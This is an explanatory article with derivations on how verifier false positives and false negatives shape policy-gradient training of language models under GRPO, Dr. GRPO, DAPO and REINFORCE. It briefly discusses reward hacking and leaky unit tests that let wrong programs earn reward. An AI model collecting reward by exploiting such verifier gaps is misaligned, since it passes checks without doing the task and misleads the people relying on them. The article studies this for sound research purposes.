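# How verifier false positives and false negatives affect policy-gradient reinforcement learning differently

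## Verifiers, rewards and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a program, rather than a person, to judge its outputs. The model attempts a problem several times, the program checks each attempt, and the training step makes the attempts that passed more probable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. The checking program, or verifier, takes little compute and needs no human annotation, and many researchers have assumed that a model would find it hard to game.

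The verifier sometimes passes a wrong output (a false positive) or rejects a correct one (a false negative). These errors need not be equally harmful, and a common view holds that false positives are much worse. Evaluating that view requires some algebra.

### What a verifier does, and how it goes wrong

Suppose a mathematics problem has the answer 1/2. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a final answer in a marked place. The verifier extracts that answer, compares it with the stored reference and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used this rule and compared answers with Math-Verify, an open-source checker.

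In programming, the verifier runs the code. A standard training set is MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), in which each problem has a plain-English description and about three unit tests, which check that the function returns the expected value for a given input. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Some studies use the fraction of tests passed instead, but the algebra below assumes the all-or-nothing reward because it is easier to analyse.

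False negatives in mathematics come largely from notation. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a reference answer $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$ and an output $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$. These are the same number, but a verifier that compares strings of characters may reject the output. False negatives remain common even with better parsing. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used tool that recognizes many equivalent expressions. Two language models re-graded the answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct, which Xu and colleagues counted as false negatives. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. A manual check of 200 of these cases found one mistake.

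Thin tests produce the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. Suppose a task asks for a primality test and checks it only on 7, 10 and 13. A program that returns "true" for every odd number passes all three checks but is wrong about 9. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found such false positives during training. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original MBPP tests, then ran the rewarded programs through MBPP+, which adds roughly 105 tests per task. Of these programs, 2,821 failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all of them and found that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5% because the cases cluster on a few tasks. Most of the others failed for reasons outside the program, such as a defective extra test or a time limit. The stricter verifier therefore had false negatives of its own, and counting every failure as wrong code would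 have roughly doubled the number of wrong programs.

### From expected reward to an update

The model in training is the policy: for a given problem it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ to every possible output $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, the average reward the policy earns on the problem is

$$V(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y).$$

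Training should change $\theta$ so that $V$ goes up, which calls for the gradient of $V$. The verifier does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$,

$$\nabla V=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, and sampling can estimate it. Draw $G$ outputs, let the verifier score them, and compute

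$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

This is the REINFORCE update. The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes output $y_i$ more probable, and the reward $r_i$ scales the step in that direction. A passed output has weight 1. A rejected output has weight 0 and adds nothing to the sum, but it still loses some probability indirectly, because all the probabilities must add up to one. The update uses only the verifier's verdict, not whether the output is actually correct.

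In practice nobody uses REINFORCE in this bare form, because the estimate is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from every reward. It costs nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Liu and colleagues give the same derivation token by token. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the variance of the estimates.

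Suppose a policy has only two outputs, one right and one wrong, each with probability 1/2, and its single parameter is the log-odds of the right one. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is $+\tfrac12$ for the right output and $-\tfrac12$ for the wrong one, and the true gradient is $\tfrac14$. Without a baseline, a sample of the right output gives an estimate of $\tfrac12$ and a sample of the wrong output gives 0. With a baseline of $b=\tfrac12$, the right output gives $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ and the wrong one gives $(-\tfrac12)(-\tfrac12)=\tfrac14$, so every sample gives the exact gradient. With real policies a baseline never removes all the variance, but the mechanism is the same. The baseline also changes the wrong output's weight from 0 to $-\tfrac12$, so the update now pushes its probability down directly.

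### Comparing outputs within a group

Something has to supply the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, trains a second network to predict it, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid the expense. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

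$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j .$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$, the signed weight that replaces $r_i$ in the update. The full GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each output, clips the change in each token's probability so that one batch cannot move the policy too far, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. At the first gradient step after sampling, the clipping has no effect, and only the advantage determines whether the update pushes an output's probability up or down.

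With 0/1 rewards, the mean and standard deviation of a group of $G$ outputs depend only on $k$, the number that passed. The mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this formula to compare GRPO with its two best-known variants, which differ from it in how they use $\sigma$.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from Liu and colleagues, leaves out the division by $\sigma$, so that $A_i=r_i-\bar r$. They objected that $\sigma$ is small when nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. They also removed the averaging over tokens, because it favours long wrong outputs over short ones. The mean $\bar r$ includes the output's own reward, so it is not quite the independent baseline of the derivation above. The textbook *Reinforcement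 Learning* (2024) shows that this only rescales the advantage. Comparing each output with the mean of the *other* outputs gives the same advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, which is 8/7 for a group of eight.

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), introduced in *DAPO* (2025), keeps GRPO's division by $\sigma$ but discards groups whose outputs all pass or all fail. In such a group every $r_i$ equals $\bar r$, so every advantage is zero and the group takes up room in the batch without contributing any gradient. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. The paper reports results as it adds its changes one at a time, and this one, added last, raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. DAPO uses rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0, but subtracting the mean and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the same advantages.

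### Error rates, worked out for eight outputs

For example, a group might have eight outputs to one problem, four right and four wrong. The verifier passes two of the right outputs and one of the wrong ones.

| Quantity | Meaning | In this group |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate $\alpha$ | share of wrong outputs that pass | 1/4 |
| False-negative rate $\beta$ | share of right outputs that fail | 2/4 = 1/2 |
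| Youden's index $J=1-\alpha-\beta$ | how strongly the verdict tracks correctness | 1/4 |
| Solve rate $p$ | share of all outputs that are right | 4/8 = 1/2 |
| Pass rate $q$ | share of all outputs that pass | 3/8 |
| Precision | share of passed outputs that are right | 2/3 |

The pass rate follows from the other quantities. Wrong outputs contribute $\alpha(1-p)$ passes and right ones contribute $(1-\beta)p$, so

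$$q=\alpha(1-p)+(1-\beta)p=\alpha+Jp,$$

which here is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac38$, as it should be. $J$ is also the gap between how often right outputs pass and how often wrong ones do, $\tfrac12-\tfrac14$. A perfect verifier has $J=1$. At $J=0$ the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong outputs pass more often than right ones.

The verifier passes $k=3$ of the eight outputs in this group, so $\bar r=0.375$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{15}/8\approx0.48$. GRPO gives each passed output an advantage of $+1.29$ and each rejected one $-0.77$, while Dr. GRPO gives $+0.625$ and $-0.375$. DAPO keeps the group because it contains both passed and rejected outputs, and weights it as GRPO does. Under each rule, the two right outputs that the verifier rejected get the same negative weight as the three wrong outputs it rejected.

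Many published error figures are not $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The 38.5% reported by Xu and colleagues is the share of *rejected* answers that were right, whereas $\beta$ is the share of *right* answers that the verifier rejected. The conversion depends on the solve rate. If no wrong answer had passed, 38.5% would correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.16 for a policy that solves 80% of its problems, and about 0.63 for one that solves half. Precision also depends on the solve rate, so a verifier with a fixed $\alpha$ has high precision on easy problems and low precision on hard ones. When $p=0$, the formula for $q$ reduces to $q=\alpha$, every pass is false, and $\beta$ is undefined because there are no right outputs to reject.

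Gupta and Joshi report both rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.104$, so $J\approx0.90$. A language model acting as verifier had $\alpha=0.336$ and $\beta=0.162$, so $J\approx0.50$. In the work they survey, answer-matching rules fairly often err towards rejection and model judges towards acceptance. One exception is a reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

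All of these numbers depend on how "right" is defined. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is a true positive if only the final answer counts, but a false positive if the reasoning counts too. Usually the standard is the final answer or, for code, the program's behaviour on every valid input.

### The claim

The claim at issue is that a false positive reinforces wrong behaviour, while a false negative mainly leaves correct behaviour unrewarded. Gupta and Joshi write that false negatives "remove learning signal rather than reward wrong behavior", though they add that this has a drawback. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes stress-testing verifiers before training, calls both errors undesirable but links false positives more directly to reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing the task.

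Xu and colleagues measured how often false negatives withhold the gradient. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO in groups of eight outputs and re-graded the outputs as training went on. At one early stage, Prime Verifier found no correct output in 50% of the groups, while re-grading found none in 35%. The other 15% of groups contained at least one correct output but produced no gradient because Prime Verifier rejected all eight. Xu and colleagues also warn that false negatives can mislead the optimization, which is a separate problem from withholding the gradient.

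Both complaints can be correct, because the claim depends on the baseline, the normalization and the difficulty of the problem, which its short form leaves out. A rejected output has zero weight under REINFORCE without a baseline but negative weight with one, so a baseline may directly lower the probability of a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Normalization changes how much each verdict counts, and it gives a large weight to an output that is the only one in its group to pass. The difficulty of the problem affects how likely it is that such a pass is false.

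It also matters whether the error repeats. A random error occurs independently on each attempt, whatever the output, whereas a systematic error depends on some property of the output or the problem, so the policy can encounter it repeatedly. Zhang's leaky tests produce systematic errors because the same wrong program passes every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from experiments with systematic errors that a verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to how training will go.

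## What a single wrong verdict does to the update

Take one problem, sample eight outputs, and let the verifier get exactly one of the eight verdicts wrong. The effect depends on how the training rule turns verdicts into weights. Three conventions are worth comparing: a reward of 0 or 1 with no baseline, the same reward minus the group mean, and a reward of −1 or +1 with no baseline. In each case the update keeps the REINFORCE form,

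$$\hat g=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}A_i\,s_i,\qquad s_i=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i),$$

and only the weights $A_i$ differ. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all eight weights by a common factor and leaves their signs alone.)

### Reward 0 or 1

Plain REINFORCE gives an output a weight of 1 if the verifier passes it and 0 if the verifier rejects it. If the verifier rejects a right output, that output's term drops out of the sum and the other seven terms stay the same. The rejection adds no term that pushes against the output. If the verifier passes a wrong output, a new term $\frac18 s_i$ enters the sum, and the step points partly towards that output.

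Both errors change the weight on one response's gradient by exactly 1, but a false negative removes an update toward a correct response, while a false positive adds an update toward an incorrect one. Under this convention, the common claim is true as stated.

The rule amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own outputs that pass the verifier. An older method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), does this explicitly. It samples outputs, keeps those that pass, and trains the model to make them more probable. Its gradient is the same sum of $s_i$ over the passes. A false negative therefore leaves a correct output out of the training set, and a false positive puts an incorrect one in.

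### Subtracting the group mean

For a given output, let $k$ be the number of *other* outputs in the group that pass. If the verifier passes the given output, the group mean is $(k+1)/8$ and the output's weight is $1-(k+1)/8=(7-k)/8$. If the verifier rejects it, the mean is $k/8$ and the weight is $-k/8$.

| Other outputs that pass ($k$) | Weight if the verifier passes this output | Weight if the verifier rejects it |
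|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.875 |

Flipping the verdict moves the output's weight by 7/8 in every row. It also moves the mean by 1/8, so each of the other seven weights shifts by 1/8 the opposite way. A false negative and a false positive therefore change the weights by equal amounts with opposite signs, so the asymmetry between them must come from the weight's final value.

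The last column gives the weight of a right output that the verifier wrongly rejects. Because of the baseline, this weight is negative if any other output in the group passed and zero otherwise. If three others passed, it is −0.375, the same as for every wrong output in the group, and the update directly lowers the right output's probability.

The middle column gives the weight on a wrong output that the verifier passes. This weight is positive in every row except the last, where all eight outputs pass and every weight is zero. There the false positive reinforces nothing, but the wrong output avoids the weight of −0.875 it would otherwise have received. At $k=7$ the two errors have swapped roles, with the false negative pushing an output in the wrong direction and the false positive removing a correction.

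Verifiers reject correct outputs often enough for this to matter. In the TinyV experiments, Xu and colleagues found that by the end of training, for 46.7% of the training problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had produced at least one correct output that Prime Verifier rejected. When another output in the same group passed, GRPO lowered the probability of a correct output.

### Reward −1 or +1

If accepted outputs get +1, rejected outputs get −1, and there is no baseline, each output's weight depends only on its own verdict. Either kind of wrong verdict changes that weight by 2. A false negative always penalizes a correct output, even when the other seven outputs in the group all failed. This scheme is equivalent to a 0/1 reward with a fixed baseline of ½ and a doubled step size, since $2r-1=2(r-\tfrac12)$.

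Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe this rule as fine-tuning on the passed outputs and "unlearning" the rejected ones, and suggest that the unlearning is less stable. They trained two models on mathematics problems, with four outputs per problem, and averaged accuracy over three test sets. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of −1 and +1 reached 53.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2% on LLaMA-3.2-3B. When they dropped every problem whose four outputs all got the same verdict, accuracy rose to 56.4% and 28.5%, almost the same as GRPO's 56.3% and 28.4%.

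They attribute most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE to the top row of the table above, where every output in a group is rejected. GRPO subtracts the mean, which gives these outputs zero weight, whereas REINFORCE's −1 reward pushes all of them down. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that, in general, suppressing failures moves probability to other outputs, but a group containing only failures doesn't show which outputs should receive it.

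Xiong and colleagues' result is about groups in which every output was rejected, so the update pushed outputs down with no alternative to push up. It bears on false negatives only indirectly, because they did not inject verdict errors and most of the rejected outputs were presumably wrong. But a false negative on a group's only right output produces such a group, and the update then pushes that output down with the others.

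### The claim with its conditions

The claim has two halves, and they hold under different conditions.

- *A false positive reinforces a wrong output.* This holds for both conventions without a baseline. With the group mean subtracted, it holds unless every other output passes.
- *A false negative only leaves a right output unrewarded.* This holds for the 0/1 reward without a baseline. With the group mean subtracted, it holds only if no other output passes. With a reward of −1 or +1 it never holds.

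GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO all subtract the group mean, so for them the second half fails in any group with another pass.

Although they weight rejected outputs differently, a rule that ignores them and a rule that pushes them down move the policy in the same direction when averaged over many groups, because all three conventions have the same expected update up to a positive factor. For groups of eight, that factor is 1 for the plain 0/1 reward, 7/8 once the group mean is subtracted, and 2 for the −1/+1 reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factor with the group mean subtracted is $1-1/G$ for groups of size $G$.

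A constant that cancels on average can still affect single updates. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave a policy two options with rewards 1 and 0 and used a baseline of −1, so the weights were 2 and 1. Sampling the worse option then raised its probability. Over 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled permanently on the worse option. They used the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps for improbable outputs, and they prove a convergence result in favour of the ordinary gradient, so the lock-in may not carry over to the ordinary gradient.

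### What an ignored output loses

How can an output with weight zero move at all? A language model picks each token with a softmax: every option has a score, its logit, and the options' probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of their logits. For a softmax over options $j$ with logits $z_j$,

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(y)}{\partial z_j}=\mathbf 1[j=y]-\pi(j),$$

a formula that *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) uses in its proofs. Pushing $y$ up raises its logit by $1-\pi(y)$ and lowers every other logit by that option's own probability. An option that the verifier rejected goes down with the rest whenever something else passes.

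Suppose the model has solved a problem and writes the correct answer as a fraction with probability 5/8 or as a decimal with probability 3/8. In a group of eight outputs, five use the fraction and three use the decimal. With a plain 0/1 reward, the log-odds of the fraction rise by 3/8 for each passed fraction and fall by 5/8 for each passed decimal (leaving out the step size and the factor of 1/8 in front of the sum). If all eight pass, the changes cancel, since $5\cdot\tfrac38-3\cdot\tfrac58=0$. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the decimals, that output has weight zero, and the total becomes $5\cdot\tfrac38-2\cdot\tfrac58=\tfrac58$ in favour of the fraction. The update makes the decimal less likely even though no output has a negative weight.

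Subtracting the group mean gives the rejected decimal −7/8 and the other seven outputs +1/8 each. The total is again 5/8. Rewards of −1 and +1 give 5/4, the same change at twice the scale. So in this choice between two options, ignoring the rejected output and punishing it have the same effect, apart from scale.

This is because the conventions differ, apart from scale, by a constant added to every weight. That constant multiplies the sum of the $s_i$, which is zero when the group contains each option in proportion to its probability. Real groups match the policy only roughly, and a group of eight whole outputs is far from matching it, because there are astronomically many possible texts, each with a tiny probability. When another output passes, the logit of such a text falls only by its own probability, which is almost nothing, whereas a direct weight of −0.375 lowers it noticeably. The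 distinction between ignoring and punishing therefore matters for a rare solution but makes little difference to a choice between two common notations.

The indirect loss is also uneven. If one wrong option holds most of the probability, it loses the most when a right option passes, and a rejected right option with low probability may gain a little. But the rejected option's probability always falls relative to that of the option that passed.

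Training on passes alone seems to narrow a policy. Xiong and colleagues report that RAFT, which trains only on passes, led to a rapid drop in entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. RAFT improved faster than GRPO in the first 100 to 200 iterations and then fell behind. But the final gap depended heavily on implementation. A version of RAFT with importance weights and clipping reached 56.1% on the Qwen model, within 0.2 points of GRPO. Some narrowing also happens without any verdict errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO as a competition between recurring types of solution and find that, among the right ones, the type with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. A false negative can influence the outcome of that competition.

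### A problem the policy nearly always solves

To see what a flipped verdict does to accuracy, rather than to one output, it helps to lump outputs into two outcomes, right and wrong, as Rad and colleagues do in the simplest version of their model. With solve rate $p$, a unit of weight on a right output raises the log-odds of being right by $1-p$, and a unit on a wrong output lowers them by $p$. Here are the totals for a group that mirrors the solve rate, again without the step size and the factor of 1/8:

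| Push towards right answers | 7 of 8 outputs right | 1 of 8 outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts correct | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| One right output rejected | 6/8 | 0 |
| One wrong output passed | 0 | 6/8 |

These are the numbers for the plain 0/1 reward. Subtracting the mean gives the same ones, and the −1/+1 reward doubles them.

On the easy problem, a single false negative reduces accuracy only slightly, because six right outputs still pass and supply most of the push. But the right output that the verifier rejected now has a weight of −0.75 before scaling under GRPO's baseline. If it differs from the others only in notation, the update just discourages that notation. If it took a different and perhaps better route to the answer, the loss matters more, and accuracy does not measure it.

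On the easy problem, the false positive does more harm than the false negative, as the common view holds, but for a different reason. Passing the single wrong output cancels the whole push towards right answers and leaves no net push towards wrong ones. The policy therefore stays where it is, with a one-in-eight chance of repeating the mistake. The common view attributes this kind of harm, a missed chance to learn, to false negatives.

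On the harder problem, the order reverses, and a single false negative does more damage than a single false positive. Rejecting the only right output eliminates the group's contribution, while passing one of the seven wrong outputs reduces it by a seventh. Which kind of error does more harm overall on hard problems depends on the error rates, because each such group offers seven chances of a false positive and only one of a false negative.

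### A problem the policy never solves

If the solve rate is exactly zero, the verifier has no correct output to reject, so only the part of the claim about false positives applies. With correct verdicts, all eight outputs fail and the problem contributes nothing to the update under the 0/1 reward, whether or not the group mean is subtracted. If the verifier wrongly passes one output, the problem's entire contribution to the update comes from that error.

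A false pass can make a policy that was guessing start to settle on a particular wrong answer. Suppose the policy spreads its probability evenly over eight different wrong answers and samples each of them once. If the verifier passes one, the update raises that answer seven times as much as it lowers each of the others. If the verifier passes the same answer again, the policy settles on it further. The two-outcome model does not capture this, because it counts all wrong outputs as one. In that model accuracy starts at zero and stays there, and Rad and colleagues note that a policy with no probability on right answers cannot leave that state by this kind of training.

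Few problems are impossible for a model, so a solve rate of, say, 1% is a more useful case. About 7.7% of groups of eight then contain a right output, or one group in 13. If the verifier judges that output correctly, the log-odds of being right rise by 0.99 under the plain 0/1 reward and by 0.875 with the group mean subtracted. If the verifier rejects it, both increases are zero, and it takes about 13 more groups, on average, to sample another right output. A baseline does not help. *Zero Collapse* (2026), a study of policy gradients in environments where the reward jumps discontinuously, found that a baseline steadied learning while the policy still sampled informative outcomes but gave no systematic direction for recovery once those were effectively gone.

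With a reward of −1 or +1, the same false negative turns a gain of 1.06 into a loss of 0.92, so the update discourages the rare success almost as strongly as it should have encouraged it. In the two-outcome model, the groups without a right output compensate for this on average, because each pushes eight wrong outputs down and thereby raises the log-odds of being right by 0.08. This works only because any probability taken from wrong outputs must go to the right one. A language model that becomes less likely to give eight particular wrong answers can become more likely to give other wrong answers instead.

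## Why random errors of both kinds count equally on average

The harm from a single wrong verdict varies from group to group, but training averages over many groups. If the errors are random, false positives and false negatives have the same average effect, and only the sum of their rates matters.

### The expected update

Let $c$ be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A verifier with random errors passes right outputs with probability $1-\beta$ and wrong ones with probability $\alpha$, whatever else is true of them. Both cases fit into one line:

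$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]=\alpha+J\,c,\qquad J=1-\alpha-\beta.$$

Multiplying by the score $s=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,s]=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[s]+J\,\mathbb{E}[c\,s]=J\,\nabla p.$$

The first term vanishes because $\mathbb{E}[s]=0$, which is also why a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The remaining term is $J$ times $\nabla p$, the gradient that a perfect verifier would give. Subtracting the group mean multiplies both the noisy and the clean gradient by $1-1/G$, so their ratio is still $J$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for the expected gradient of Dr. GRPO.

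The expected update depends on the two error rates only through their sum. A verifier with $\alpha=0.3$ and no false negatives, one with $\beta=0.3$ and no false positives, and one with $\alpha=\beta=0.15$ all have $J=0.7$, so each gives an expected update that is 70% of the clean one.

The noisy verifier passes right and wrong outputs at the same rates as a verifier that passes a random share $\alpha$ of all outputs unchecked, rejects a random share $\beta$ unchecked, and judges the remaining share $J$ perfectly. In both cases, wrong outputs pass at rate $\alpha$ and right ones at rate $\alpha+J=1-\beta$. Unchecked passes fall on right and wrong outputs in proportion to their probabilities, so on average they don't change the policy. The same is true of unchecked rejections.

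The two kinds of error count equally on average even though the single errors worked out earlier had very unequal effects. On the problem with seven right outputs out of eight, one false positive removed the whole push of 7/8 towards right answers, while one false negative removed only 1/8. But the verifier had seven right outputs it might reject and only one wrong output it might pass. With a false negative rate of $\beta$ and a false positive rate of $\alpha$, the expected loss is $7\times\beta\times\tfrac18=\tfrac78\beta$ from false negatives and $1\times\alpha\times\tfrac78=\tfrac78\alpha$ from false positives. On the problem with one right output out of eight, the effects of the two errors swap, and so do the numbers of right and wrong outputs, so the expected losses are the same.

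If $\alpha+\beta$ exceeds 1, $J$ is negative and the expected update points away from right answers. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, wrong outputs pass 60% of the time and right ones only 50%, so $J=-0.1$. At $J=0$ the expected update is zero.

### From one update to a whole training run

Rad and colleagues turn this single-step result into a theory of how the solve rate changes over a run. They assume each problem has $K$ right and $M$ wrong types of solution, or reasoning modes. Producing an output is then like pulling one arm of a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. The policy is a softmax over the modes, and the chance that a mode passes the verifier depends only on whether it is right.

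Under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the reward, $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the average advantage is $J(1-p)/\sigma$ for a right output and $-Jp/\sigma$ for a wrong one. The expected update moves each mode's logit by its probability times this advantage, so common modes move most. Converting logits back into probabilities multiplies by the probability again. Adding up the right modes gives the solve rate's speed for a learning rate $\eta$:

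$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,C.$$

$C$ is the chance that two right outputs share a mode plus the chance that two wrong outputs do. It lies between $1/K+1/M$ and 2.

The equations for the separate modes have the form of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads if its fitness exceeds the population average. Here, a mode's fitness is its average advantage multiplied by its current probability. So when $J$ is positive, the most probable right mode eventually takes over, while the wrong modes become more equal in size. This evening out lowers $C$ and slows the removal of the last wrong answers.

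Every factor apart from $J$ is positive while $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. The solve rate climbs towards 1 when $J>0$, has no tendency to rise or fall when $J=0$, and falls towards 0 when $J<0$. Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J>0$, noise changes how long the policy takes but not where it ends. They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at $J=0.5$. Their runs on coding problems also improved when $J$ was positive and deteriorated when it was negative.

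In the equation, the speed also depends strongly on difficulty. With a perfect verifier and a fixed $C$, it is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, so the solve rate improves about 127 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

### Where the argument can fail

The claim that random errors of both kinds only slow learning, and slow it equally, needs four premises:

- Given whether an output is right, the verdict does not depend on anything else about it.
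- The steps are small enough for a run to follow its expected update.
- Training can go on for as long as it needs to.
- The training rule does not divide by the standard deviation.

Independence is the premise most likely to fail with real verifiers. Cai and colleagues note that errors which depend on an output's content leave an extra covariance term in the gradient. This term pushes the policy towards outputs that pass more often than others of the same correctness. Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 10% of right outputs and passes only one wrong solution, which it always accepts and which makes up 1% of the wrong outputs. Then $\alpha=0.01$ and $J=0.89$. Although $J$ is high, the wrong solution always passes while each right one passes only 90% of the time, so following the exact gradient for long enough would make the policy produce the wrong solution every time. Gupta and Joshi note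 that nobody has yet developed an equivalent of Rad and colleagues' theory for errors of this kind.

Error rates can also differ between problems. The derivation still holds for each problem, but with that problem's own $J$. For example, if the stored reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every right output and passes only the wrong outputs that match the reference, so $J=-\alpha$ on that problem. Training then pushes the policy away from the right answer to that problem, even if the verifier's average $J$ over the dataset is high.

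Small steps matter because each real update uses only a few samples. Rad and colleagues show that sampling adds random fluctuations proportional to the learning rate and to $1/\sqrt G$, where $G$ is the group size, and that clipping changes the expected update only at second order in the learning rate. With large steps, neither effect is negligible, and a single unlucky group can matter. Even with small steps, "twice as many" is too low. If $p=\tfrac12$ and $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac14$, the expected gradient is half the clean one but the reward varies just as much, so estimating the gradient's direction equally well takes four times as many outputs.

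Unlimited training is also an idealization. In a run of fixed length, a policy that learns more slowly ends up worse, and it is hard to tell whether an error will eventually disappear. Zhang tested the theory on the natural false positives of leaky unit tests, where $J$ is well above zero, so wrong solutions should die out. The false positives did not spread in any of the three model families. Their share drifted down as predicted in one family but stayed flat in the other two, even in a continuation to twice the length. The decline may be too slow to see, or the share may have stayed flat because the errors are systematic.

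Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the equality between the two errors. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO's expected gradient is the clean one multiplied by

$$J\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{clean}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sigma_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. (These are standard deviations over everything the policy might output, which a group of eight estimates only roughly.) The ratio depends on how the errors divide into $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the policy rarely solves a problem, nearly every reward should be 0, and false positives raise the variance. If it nearly always solves the problem, false negatives do.

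This makes false negatives the more harmful error late in training. Rad and colleagues find that the remaining share of wrong outputs eventually shrinks like $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only like $1/t$ with them. They cite this in support of an experiment in which false positives did more harm at equal $J$, but the result implies the opposite. The late-time rate therefore did not cause the gap in that experiment.

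### A penalty for drifting lowers the endpoint

"Rate, not fate" also assumes that nothing holds the policy back. But the full GRPO objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before training, and this penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. With penalty strength $\lambda$ and no division by the standard deviation, the objective is the pass rate minus the penalty. Since $q=\alpha+Jp$, this is

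$$\alpha+Jp-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}=\alpha+J\Big(p-\frac{\lambda}{J}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

For positive $J$, the constant $\alpha$ and the overall factor $J$ do not affect which policy is best. The noisy verifier therefore leads to the same optimum as a perfect one with the penalty raised from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/J$. At $J=0.5$ the penalty is effectively twice as strong, whether the errors are false positives or false negatives.

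If the policy can assign any probabilities to outputs, the optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{\bar r/\lambda}$, where $\bar r$ is that output's chance of passing, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Right outputs have $\bar r=1-\beta$ and wrong ones have $\bar r=\alpha$, so this multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\lambda}$. The table gives the resulting solve rate for a problem that the reference model solves 20% of the time.

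| $J$ | Solve rate at the optimum, $\lambda=0.25$ | Solve rate at the optimum, $\lambda=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −0.1 | 14% | 3% |

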